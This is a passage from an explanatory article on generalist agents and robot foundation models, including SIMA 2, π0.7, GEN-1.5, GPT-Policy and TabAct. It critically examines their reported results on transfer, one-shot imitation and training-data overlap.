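Another experiment put two copies of one AdA network in the same world with a shared goal. They did better than one copy with a partner that acted at random, but this is weak evidence of cooperation, since any competent partner should help more than a random one. The recordings are stronger evidence because they show the copies starting to split the work as the trials went on, although training had rewarded only the shared goal.

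AdA's ability to adapt is limited to XLand. Its test tasks were new combinations from the same generator, with familiar physics and controls, and it received its goals in an artificial code. Training in XLand could not have taught it what a campfire is or how to read a menu. AdA could make some use of a demonstration in the first trial, but human demonstrations did not enable it to solve tasks beyond the range it had trained on.

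### SIMA 2: turning Gemini into a player

DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial video games. The first, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". It learned language from scratch, so it was limited to the vocabulary in its annotated recordings. By the end of that year, other researchers were building agents from language models. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) took one model that handles text and images and adapted it to robot manipulation, navigation, games and software interfaces. In a simulated home, the adapted model picked up objects in 83% of attempts in rooms it had not seen.

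The SIMA Team (2025) built SIMA 2 on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. Like a human player, the agent sees the screen but has no access to the game's internal data. It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which software translates into key presses and mouse movements, whereas Gato needed special tokens for its actions. The same text output can also include remarks to the user and private reasoning.

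The training began with supervised fine-tuning, mostly on recordings of people playing. In some sessions one person watched and gave instructions while another played, so that each instruction came before the actions it caused. Human recordings contain no written reasoning, so the developers used the larger Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of them. They also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data to limit forgetting. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for completing tasks that software could check and for correctly answering questions about what was on the screen.

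In its training games and research environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players. DeepMind made these measurements itself, and time limits lowered the human players' scores. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and players also had to cope with technical delays. Without the limits, people did considerably better at combat, which remained one of SIMA 2's weaknesses.

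To test transfer, SIMA 2 also played two games it had not been trained to play, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, where the tasks came from a set called MineDojo. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 completed two at least once and SIMA 2 completed 26. ASKA was the stricter test because it first became available in June 2024, whereas Gemini's pretraining had already given SIMA 2 knowledge of Minecraft.

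For comparison, people who had never played these games succeeded in about 32% of ASKA tasks and 19% of Minecraft tasks on a first attempt. The SIMA Team describes its agent as approaching that level but warns against relying too heavily on the comparison. People tended to run out of time, and the agent to search in the wrong places. People also improved so fast that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks. The figures therefore cover only the first encounter with a game, whereas AdA's experiments measured performance after it. SIMA 2 has a short memory because a long context would slow its reactions.

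### What the language model brought, and what it cost

Gemini rarely succeeded at game tasks without game training. On automatically scored tasks from the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. General knowledge of games was not enough for either model to use the keyboard and mouse effectively. GPT-3 could handle many language problems with only a task description in the prompt, but Gemini needed a large set of human recordings and many gradient steps to play these games.

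Once it had that control, however, SIMA 2 could combine it with knowledge that wasn't in the recordings. The gameplay instructions it trained on were all in English, yet it also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it identified the red house. Gato and AdA had no comparable knowledge.

It is harder to establish how much of the improvement over SIMA 1 comes from Gemini, because SIMA 2 also had a stage of reinforcement learning and one more training game, and the published comparison does not separate these effects. Gato's experiments did isolate the effect of pretraining on text and images, which helped on only one of four tasks. Gato was tiny by 2025 standards, though, and its actions were arbitrary numbers, whereas SIMA 2 uses words that Gemini had already learned. This may make it easier for SIMA 2 to connect its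 actions with the rest of its knowledge.

The game training also weakened some of Gemini's existing abilities. Compared with the original model, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower on a programming test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, and it is minor compared with earlier action models that lost the ability to hold a conversation at all. But a 20% drop in the science score is a substantial loss if the same weights are supposed to serve other purposes. For problems that need more thought, the researchers left the agent unchanged and used Gemini Pro to direct it. Pro reviews the recent video at intervals and sends SIMA 2 instructions in ordinary language.

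### Practice without human players

Human recordings are expensive. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that general agents could not rely on demonstrations alone, and saw promise in AI-generated worlds. SIMA 2's self-improvement experiments aimed to improve the agent without new demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. Training on the scored attempts then changes SIMA 2's weights, so it keeps the skills it acquires, whereas AdA lost what it had worked out as soon as a series of trials ended.

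The first experiment used a fixed list of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

The same Gemini-based judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning the judge's biases. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions so that its scores would agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings. The player, task-setter and judge are all based on Gemini, so if they misinterpret a scene in the same way, none of them will catch the mistake.

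A second experiment in ASKA depended less on the judge. After practising on tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent played a new game under a person's instructions. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, a result that does not depend on a model's score.

DeepMind then moved SIMA 2's practice to explorable, photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. SIMA 2 trained on finding things in city scenes, such as a lollipop in a candy shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised, such as walking to a red mushroom. Most of these tasks involved finding the way to an object, which is easier than crafting or combat, and Gemini again scored the attempts.

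## π0.7: a robot model that recombines trained skills

Robot arms differ in length, weight, joints and grippers, so a command that lifts a cup with one arm may knock it over with another. As Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) explains, there is also no web-sized collection of robot data, so developers have had to record a large amount of data for each new skill on each robot.

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up founded in 2024, makes foundation models meant to reduce this work. In April 2026 it presented π0.7 and claimed that the model shows the first signs of combining trained skills to do tasks it was not trained on. The company ran and scored the tests itself. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* points out that there is no common method for checking such results independently, because every team uses its own test conditions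 and definition of success.

### How an image and a sentence become a motion

According to the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), the first foundation models in robotics, from 2018 to 2021, recognised objects and interpreted requests, while a separate, hand-engineered controller handled the motion. A vision-language-action model does both jobs, taking images and a language instruction and outputting robot motions.

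The name comes from Google DeepMind's RT-2, which *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took a model that already handled images and text and trained it to output robot actions, each written as a short string of numbers. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 could use knowledge from the web, for example to choose a rock as an improvised hammer, but its physical skills were limited to those in its robot data.

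The largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three actions per second. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, could produce up to 50 because it added a separate module for motion. The company's new model, described in the technical report *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), also has two parts. The first is Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on images and text. It receives views from up to four cameras, some frames from the last few seconds, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt. The second is the "action expert", a transformer with 860 million parameters that reads Gemma's internal results and produces 50 consecutive motor commands at a time.

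The action expert uses flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a motion in a few steps. In its standard form, training takes a recorded motion a, mixes it with random noise ε, and teaches the network the direction that leads from the noise to the motion:

x = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

loss = ‖v(x, t, images, prompt) − (a − ε)‖²

Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportion of real motion in the mixture x, and v is the network's output. When the robot is working, there is no recording to mix in, so the action expert starts from pure noise and follows the directions it predicts. π0.7 takes five steps. If the noise puts one joint command at −0.2 and the right value is 0.8, the ideal direction is 1.0. Each step adds a fifth of that, so the command moves to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and then 0.8.

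Flow matching is more complicated than predicting the motion directly, but it can handle the common case where operators do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of the human operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right. A network trained to minimise its average error would predict a path down the middle, and the robot would hit the cup. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand one.

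On most of the company's robots, 50 commands last one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a new chunk based on fresh images, so it can react if a shirt slips. The agent that rebooked the dentist appointment used the same loop, but with web pages instead of camera images.

The training data comes from many kinds of robot, with one arm or two, fixed or on wheels. Most of the demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The developers added recordings of robots run by earlier models, first-person videos of people doing chores, and ordinary web data. They also prevented the action expert's training from changing Gemma's weights. Gemma instead learns about motion through a separate task, predicting actions as tokens, which makes its training more stable.

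In 2024, Physical Intelligence tested how much starting from a pretrained model helps. π0 averaged 0.88 out of 1 on five tasks, while a version without pretraining on images and text averaged 0.31. That version also had only 470 million parameters, against more than 3 billion for π0, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

### Learning from bad demonstrations

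Earlier π models received a short description of the task, such as "clean the kitchen". The prompt for π0.7 can also contain the next subtask, labels for speed and quality, and images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A prompt for laundry might read:

```
Task: fold the shirt. Subtask: grasp the left sleeve.
Speed: 2000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false.
```

The speed label gives the length of the whole episode in time steps. For example, 2,000 steps on a robot that runs at 50 steps per second is 40 seconds. Software can read the length from the recording, but people assign the quality score, from 1 to 5, and mark the segments that contain mistakes.

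The labels allow π0.7 to train on clumsy and failed attempts, which developers normally filter out. To see why, consider a model that knows only the task. Its training teaches it the whole mixture of behaviour in the data:

P(motion | task) = Σ P(motion | task, quality) × P(quality | task)

If 60% of the recorded folds are sloppy, a model trained without quality scores in its prompts should produce sloppy folds about 60% of the time. With the scores included, it learns a separate distribution for each one. The operator then always asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recorded episodes reached. The bad episodes are still useful because they contain crumpled shirts and failed grasps that careful demonstrators rarely produce, and the model learns what tends to happen after them.

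During training, the developers left out all these labels in 15% of examples, so the model also learned to work without them. The software can therefore calculate one motion with the labels and another without them, then amplify the change the labels made. Ai and colleagues used this adjustment on tasks that require dexterity.

The π0.7 researchers tested the labels by sorting their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each time with and without labels. Adding worse recordings kept improving performance with labels but could reduce it without them. This is good evidence for the method on one task. But a label can only select among behaviours in the data, so if no recording shows a shirt folded well, asking for quality 5 will probably not help much.

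A second model, with 14 billion parameters, generates the images of the next subgoal. It started as a general image generator and editor. A picture of the gripper on a fridge handle shows how to hold the handle, a detail missing from the instruction "open the fridge door". The model generates a new image for each camera when the subtask changes, or after four seconds. This requires four high-end graphics processors and takes 1.25 seconds, during which the robot keeps moving.

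The generated images mattered most when an instruction went against a pattern in the training data. For example, robots in the training data moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way, and π0.7 needed the generated images to do the reverse. The image model's training data covers far more of the world than any robot's experience does, and the generated images pass some of that knowledge to the robot.

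### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

π0.7 did some short new tasks without help. It pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones and spun a desk fan, although the company had collected no robot data for these tasks. The best-known longer task is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the researchers tried in three ways.

Physical Intelligence first gave π0.7 only the overall instruction. According to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. The technical report also says that simply asking the robot to do a long, unfamiliar task would not work.

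Next, a person coached the robot one instruction at a time. Ai and colleagues list the five commands: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, and close the air fryer. Coaching worked much better, and generated images improved the results further. The earlier models π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same kind of coaching because they could not follow the instructions well enough.

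Finally, the team fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 on records of the coaching sessions. This copy, the "high-level policy", takes the scene and the previous instructions as input and writes the next instruction, replacing the coach. The robot then loaded the air fryer on its own about as well as it had with a live coach. The same approach worked for four other tasks, including toasting a bagel. Nobody had to steer the robot by hand to teach it the new task, though the method still requires a person's time and some gradient steps. Another robot model, GEN-1.5, learns instead from a demonstration placed in its context.

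It is hard to tell how reliable these results are. The report plots the air fryer results as average progress on a four-point scale, with one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, placing it inside and closing the fryer, but its text doesn't give exact rates or the number of attempts. Its only overall figures are success rates that were often above 90% on tasks seen in training and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot.

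The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In an interview republished in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi describes an early air fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of improving the explanation of the task. The model's weights had not changed, so it already had the ability. But half an hour of trial and error on the test task is also a form of adaptation, so a fair comparison would give the older models the same half hour.

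In the coached experiment, the coach decides which steps the task requires and in what order, so the coach does much of the recombining. π0.7 contributes the ability to carry out each step on an unfamiliar appliance. The short tasks and an experiment with laundry are better evidence that the model can recombine skills by itself.

### Folding shirts with a different robot

Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry data with a small, light, two-armed robot. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier. The training data included shirt folding with other robots and other tasks with the UR5e, but no folding with the UR5e.

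For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots. All ten had used the small robot extensively, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Average progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators, 30 attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with generated images, number of attempts not stated | 85.6% | 80% |

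The match is less exact than the last column suggests. No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so the human rate must come from a different count or some unexplained weighting. The sample is also small: if people had succeeded 24 times out of 30, their true success rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. π0.7 seems to have succeeded roughly as often as experts on their first few tries, but with somewhat less progress on average. The robot is also hard to steer remotely, and the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

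The robot's technique is harder to explain as copying. On the small robot, operators usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e, π0.7 instead approached the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of that robot's longer arms. In another test, it put shirts into a bag with a single UR5e arm, although in the training data one arm held the bag open while the other filled it.

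Transfer was harder between robots that were less alike. All three recent π models could set a table on a robot that had no recordings of that task, because several other robots had supplied recordings. When the only recordings came from the UR5e and the test used the small robot, π0.5 did badly, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well. On shirt bagging, which required transfer from two small arms to one large arm, π0.7 was clearly ahead. If this holds up elsewhere, a company could record delicate skills on cheap, light robots and use them on industrial arms, for which demonstrations are expensive.

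Dream Labs has since made a stronger claim. In October 2026, its *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced Dream-1, a model that the company says can control two-armed robots from which it has no data. The previous model needed 30 minutes of recordings from a new robot. The announcement relies heavily on videos, and the company labels the simulated runs as "picked", so it does not establish how often Dream-1 succeeds.

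### Matching the specialists

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train versions of π0.6 for individual jobs, including folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. π0.7 does all of these jobs with one set of weights and no further training for any of them. Ai and colleagues report that it roughly matches the specialized versions' success rates and completes more items per hour when assembling boxes and folding a varied load of laundry. They present these results in charts and don't give trial counts in the text.

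Unlike Gato, which fell behind a dedicated network on Atari games, π0.7 reached this level, but it depended on the specialists to do so. Its training data includes recordings from their reinforcement learning, with labels that identify the good runs. When the researchers left out all recordings of robots working on their own, π0.7 did worse on all of these tasks. It also did worse when they kept the recordings but removed the labels. One model can therefore take over the skills of several specialists, as Gato did with its simulated tasks, but somebody still has to train the specialists first.

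Customers also still fine-tune the models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes an online service for the company's latest models, where developers upload their own data, fine-tune a model and run it on their robots. The company says its newest model needs less fine-tuning data than earlier ones.

### Had π0.7 seen the air fryer before?

The claim that π0.7 can do unseen tasks depends on what was in its training data. Physical Intelligence searched that data for air fryers and eventually found two of its own episodes, in which a robot pushes the basket closed. It also found recordings made with a different arm, called a Franka, in DROID, an open collection of robot data. The company says these were all quite different from what its robot did in the experiment.

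The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID video, the Franka arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Most of the test is the same task with a sweet potato instead of a bottle. Together with the two episodes of closing the fryer, the training data covers opening it, putting something in and closing it. The only other scored step is picking up the potato, and robots pick things up throughout the data. The Decoder compares this with a familiar problem in language models, where test questions sometimes appear in the training text.

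Ai and colleagues concede that with such varied data, it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen, because related skills may appear under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that "remixing" familiar pieces is essentially what they mean by compositional generalization. They also see little practical difference between a wholly new behaviour and a new combination, since the user can ask for either without collecting more data.

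Part of this reply is convincing. The Franka's motor commands would not work on a two-armed mobile robot, so π0.7 must at least have adapted what it learned from them. If it had simply stored a complete solution, it would probably also have done better without coaching. But the practical argument holds only for tasks similar to those in the training data. A buyer wants to know whether the robot can use a new appliance, and that may depend on whether the data include a robot using a similar one.

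One of the company's experiments comes close to testing this. The researchers removed the 20% of their robot data with the greatest variety of tasks and retrained the model. It did much worse on short unseen tasks than a model trained without a random 20%. Varied data evidently helps, but the removed data was also the most likely to contain near-copies of the test tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from general skill or from a few chance matches between training and test tasks.

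A cleaner test would remove only the near-copies from the training data. The researchers would choose the tasks in advance, then search all the data, including the human videos and open collections, for similar scenes and motions. Searching by label alone would miss incidental examples. They would train one model without the matches and another without an equal amount of unrelated data. If both could load the air fryer, the DROID video was not essential. Retraining a model of this size is expensive, and a cheaper alternative is to build an appliance with an unfamiliar mechanism after training has ended. Either test would require the wording of the instructions and the amount of coaching to be fixed beforehand, and an outside laboratory should run the trials and publish every attempt.

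## GEN-1.5: a robot model that learns from one demonstration

Before π0.7 could load an air fryer by itself, a person had to coach it through the steps and the developers had to fine-tune a copy of the model on records of the coaching. Generalist AI, another robotics company, announced in August 2026 that its model GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. Roboticists call this one-shot imitation and have pursued it for decades. Generalist AI ran and scored the tests itself.

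GEN-1.5 is the third model in a series built on the idea that robot skill improves predictably with more data and computation. Li's *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026) recounts how the developers used GEN-0 to argue for this idea in November 2025. GEN-1 followed in April 2026. It was trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical data and raised average success on several simple tasks from GEN-0's 64% to 99%. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company's claim that this "crosses into production-level success rates". But GEN-1 reached that level only after further training on the tasks. With GEN-1.5, the developers asked how little further training a new task needs. Over eight months of pretraining, the number of gradient steps they found sufficient fell from hundreds to tens to one, and they finally tried none.

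### A demonstration as a prompt

GEN-1.5 takes in video, language, readings of the robot's own position and movement, and other sensor data, and it outputs movements at 100 points per second. Its context window holds the last 30 seconds. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, an operator drags a recorded demonstration into this window, and the robot's live observations fill the rest. A 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for the robot's memory of its own attempt. The recording contains movements as well as sensor data, and it can come from the robot itself or from a person holding a pair of grippers.

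Suppose the recording shows someone twisting the lid off a glass jar, and the robot's jar stands ten centimetres further to the left. If the robot replayed the recorded movements, its grippers would miss the jar. The model has to infer that the movements matter only in relation to the jar, that one hand must hold the jar while the other turns the lid, and that the task ends when the lid is off. It also has to handle events that the recording doesn't show, such as a grip that slips. One demonstration isn't enough to infer all of this. For example, if the person lifts the jar first, that may be a necessary step or a habit. Only pretraining can make one interpretation more probable than the other.

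The company tested the model on ten short tasks. Chip's *Rewolucja w robotyce?* (2026) lists six of them: unscrewing a jar, taking money out of a wallet, stacking cups, sweeping up rubbish, opening a book and unzipping a pencil case.

| Adaptation | Data for the task | Gradient steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration in context | 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59%, average of ten tasks |
| Shortest fine-tuning | 1 minute | 1 | 66.5%, one task |
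| Brief fine-tuning | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83%, average of ten tasks |

The fine-tuned copies had about 50 times as many demonstrations, so the gap between 59% and 83% does not measure the advantage of fine-tuning itself over in-context learning. The context window could not hold that many, since five demonstrations at the average length of six seconds would fill it and leave no room for live observations. Generalist AI says that on some tasks, a demonstration in context worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same data. That comparison is fairer, but the announcement's text gives no figures for it. The text also doesn't state the number of attempts behind any of the averages.

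A more important omission is the success rate in the same scenes without a demonstration. A robot facing a closed jar may try to open it anyway, especially after training on half a million hours of data on people handling objects. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines the initial test of in-context learning as whether different evidence leads to appropriately different behaviour when conditions are otherwise equal. One of the company's recordings provides some evidence of this. The operator put two separate demonstrations in the context, unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, and the robot did both in sequence, with connecting movements that neither demonstration contained. But a recording of a successful run doesn't establish how often the prompt determines what the robot does.

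The announcement also describes prompts recorded entirely in a simulator, although the pretraining data contained no simulations. In other prompts, a person did the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras. The company says these bare-hand prompts work "in some cases" and gives no success rates for either kind.

In its comparison with GPT-3, the company wrongly says that GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% with one example and about 65% with around 100 "across a broad suite of language tasks". These numbers closely match GPT-3's scores on a single task, the random-punctuation puzzle. GPT-3's average gain from extra examples across all tasks was much smaller.

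### Why the ability might have appeared

AdA learned to adapt because its training rewarded improvement over repeated trials. GEN-1.5's developers trained it on random continuous stretches of recorded activity from homes, warehouses, factories and other places. They did not reward such improvement or arrange examples in the model's context.

Generalist AI offers two hypotheses, both borrowed from research on language models. One is that physical activity, like text, is bursty and long-tailed. The other is that physical work repeats itself. A packer who closes three boxes in 30 seconds has in effect demonstrated the task twice before starting the third. A model trained to predict the packer's next movement would make smaller errors if it reused the earlier repetitions, much as an induction head reuses earlier text.

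The repetition hypothesis is plausible, but it does not explain how the model handles the abrupt jump in a physical prompt from the demonstration to the robot's present situation. No training example contained such a jump. The company has not tested either explanation. One way to test the repetition hypothesis would be to train a smaller model on recordings without repeated cycles and see whether it still learns from a demonstration.

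### What a weight change of 0.15% shows

Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of gradient steps to learn a new task. The ten steps in Generalist AI's experiment changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%. The company takes this as a sign that fine-tuning "slightly reconfigures knowledge already present" rather than building new representations, and compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

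The small change is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the step size limits how far the weights can move. If a typical weight is 0.02 and each step changes it by at most 0.000003, ten steps can change it by at most 0.00003, or 0.15%, whether the data shows a familiar task or a completely new one.

A small change in the weights can also have a much larger effect on the output. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, filled with random weights of typical size s. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, is about 4,096 × s. A change of 0.15% then has size

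0.0015 × 4,096 × s ≈ 6.1 × s

For an input of length 1, the matrix normally produces an output of length √4,096 × s, or 64 × s. If the whole change responds to one pattern in the input, and the input matches that pattern, the change adds 6.1 × s to the output, almost 10% of its normal length. This is only an illustration, because trained matrices are not random and real changes are spread over more than one pattern. But gradient steps do concentrate on the patterns in the training examples, and the effects can add up across a network's many layers.

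Other results from the company support its interpretation better. The robot succeeds 59% of the time when given a demonstration in context, with no change to its weights. A few seconds of movement cannot teach a network to grip, turn and pull from scratch, so most of that skill must come from pretraining. The model also needed fewer steps to learn a new task as pretraining went on. It is still unclear whether ten steps can add a skill that pretraining did not supply. The company would have to test this on a task that requires an unfamiliar kind of contact or force.

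The most widely reported example, in which the robot sweeps a block into a bowl with a banana, is also relevant to this question. It came from a copy of the model fine-tuned on five minutes of sweeping with a brush. Given a dustpan instead, the robot lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. To check whether the pretraining data included anything similar, the company searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes and found nothing close. As with π0.7's air fryers, such a search can miss incidental examples.

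Some of the improvisation would be unwelcome in practice. Copies of the model trained only to put one block in one bowl sometimes began sorting blocks by colour. The company reports that improvisation is stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because the model then stays closer to its pretrained behaviour. That could also make the model harder to predict.

### Reactions from outside

Ted Xiao, a roboticist who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, called learning from a single demonstration the field's long-sought "holy grail", as Li reports. He considered GEN-1.5 the best result so far toward that goal and said it reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time. WIRED reporters who watched the robots work were struck by their inconsistency, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*. The company confirmed to the reporters that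 skills learned in context are less solid than trained ones, and its announcement also calls them more brittle.

The two reactions can both be right, because a general ability to copy new tasks would be scientifically important even at a 59% success rate, but a robot that fails about four times in ten is of little use in a warehouse. All ten tasks were also short and simple. No outside laboratory seems to have repeated the tests yet.

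### GPT-Policy: a general model with an arm

In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, without training it for robots. Their harness, GPT-Policy, gives the model tools for moving an arm and opening or closing its gripper. At each turn, the model receives camera images, the arm's position and selected frames from a demonstration, then outputs a target position and orientation for the gripper. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles, rejects targets the arm cannot reach accurately, carries out the movement and returns new images.

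In one experiment, the demonstration was a video of a person, with no record of robot movements. The researchers ran each of two tasks three times with the video and three times without it.

| Task | Video | Successes | Decisions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | No | 0 of 3 | 96.3 | 24.6 |
| | Yes | 2 of 3 | 76.7 | 18.9 |
| Pick up a notebook | No | 0 of 3 | 94.0 | 24.6 |
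| | Yes | 2 of 3 | 66.7 | 16.1 |

Decisions and minutes are averages per trial. Even with so few trials, the result is unlikely to be pure luck. If the video made no difference, both successes on a task would occur in the video trials one time in five, and this would happen on both tasks one time in 25. A trial ends as soon as the task succeeds, so the time saved is not a separate benefit.

The researchers also prompted the system with videos of a robot doing the task under human control. Without a demonstration, the system never unscrewed a bottle cap. It succeeded in two of three attempts with the video, and in all three when the prompt also included the recorded arm positions and commands. Video alone did not help it pull out a plug and put it back in the socket. The result with the recorded positions and commands is unclear, because Cheng and colleagues report two successes in three attempts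 in their table but none in their text.

Based on the times in the table, GPT-Policy takes about 15 seconds per decision, which is longer than any of GEN-1.5's demonstrations. One successful towel run used an estimated five million tokens. The two arms also collided repeatedly, and the researchers conclude that the existing safeguards are not enough for the system to run unsupervised.

### When demonstrations did not help

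A much larger test found no such benefit. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. Without demonstrations, it succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on average, ahead of all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. The comparison is not quite even, because GPT-6 Astra's prompt included a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot models did not receive.

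The researchers then gave Astra one demonstration from a different layout of the same task, either as images with the gripper's positions or as a text description. Across 340 matched pairs of attempts on 34 tasks, overall success fell somewhat.

Astra did well when the difficulty lay in understanding the task. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, compared with under 5% for every robot model. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best robot model did in 59% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues saw errors in lift height, approach angle and timing even when Astra appeared to have interpreted the task correctly. This pattern suggests that a demonstration added less because the prompt already described the task, and that it could not make Astra's movements more precise.

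How the demonstration enters the context also matters. In the video experiments by Bao and colleagues, a GPT-6 Astra agent used a separate vision-language-action model for difficult grasps. On long simulated tasks with rearranged objects, the agent succeeded 72% of the time with written notes alone and 66% when it also received the whole demonstration video. Success rose to 84% when it could open short clips as needed. With so few episodes, the drop from 72% to 66% could be chance, but the whole video clearly brought no large gain. But in failed episodes, the agent opened about 21 clips on average, compared with four in successful ones, and kept returning to a step the robot could not do.

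### One demonstration as a table of numbers

GEN-1.5 and GPT-6 Astra both have a great deal of knowledge before they are shown a demonstration. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested TabICLv2, a model with almost none of that knowledge. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a type of model that learns from a huge variety of tables to fill in a missing value in one row by using the other rows. It had no pretraining on robot data.

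The TabAct method turns each moment of a demonstration into a table row. An image network trained on ordinary pictures reduces the camera views to a short list of numbers, which form the input columns along with the robot's position. The label is the next eight actions, compressed from 56 numbers to 26. While the robot works, its current observation becomes a new row without a label. TabICLv2 predicts the label, the robot carries out the eight actions, and the process repeats.

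This resembles Retrieve and Play, which copies the action from the most similar recorded moment, but TabICLv2 can also combine rows. Suppose the demonstrator moved 2 cm when the cup was 12 cm away and 1 cm when it was 6 cm away. At 9 cm, copying gives either 1 cm or 2 cm, while a numerical predictor can give 1.5 cm.

After one demonstration, TabAct succeeded on 62.7% of attempts at unseen tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Retrieve and Play succeeded on 41.8%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 reached 41.7% after fine-tuning on the same demonstration, though it did better than TabAct on tasks that depended on spatial arrangement. With five demonstrations, TabAct's success rate rose to 81.3%.

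Xu and colleagues also ran a kind of test that the GEN-1.5 announcement doesn't include. They started the robot from identical scenes and changed only the demonstration, which showed how to open a drawer, put a bowl on a cabinet or put the bowl on a plate. TabAct did the demonstrated task in 75.6% of attempts. Three models that had learned in-context imitation from robot data did so in at most 4.4%, and they sometimes carried out a task from their training instead. Evidently, robot pretraining can make a model less responsive to a demonstration if the behaviors it learned are strong enough.

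These percentages are not comparable with GEN-1.5's. TabAct has run only in simulation and takes almost a second to predict eight actions. It also has no memory, so it cannot track which steps of a task it has already done. But it would be a useful baseline for judging claims about one-shot learning. If a table predictor did nearly as well as GEN-1.5 on the same ten tasks, the tasks would require less physical knowledge than the company supposes.

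### Knowing what to do and knowing how to move

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a demonstration can show a robot which object to take first, where to grip it and when the task is finished, but cannot give it fine control that its model and software lack. GPT-Policy's towel and notebook trials probably failed without a video because the agent chose poor grasps, and the video showed a better one. In RoboDojo, written descriptions covered much of the task, and precision was often the obstacle. GEN-1.5 has fine control from pretraining, so a few seconds of demonstration can be enough to specify the task.

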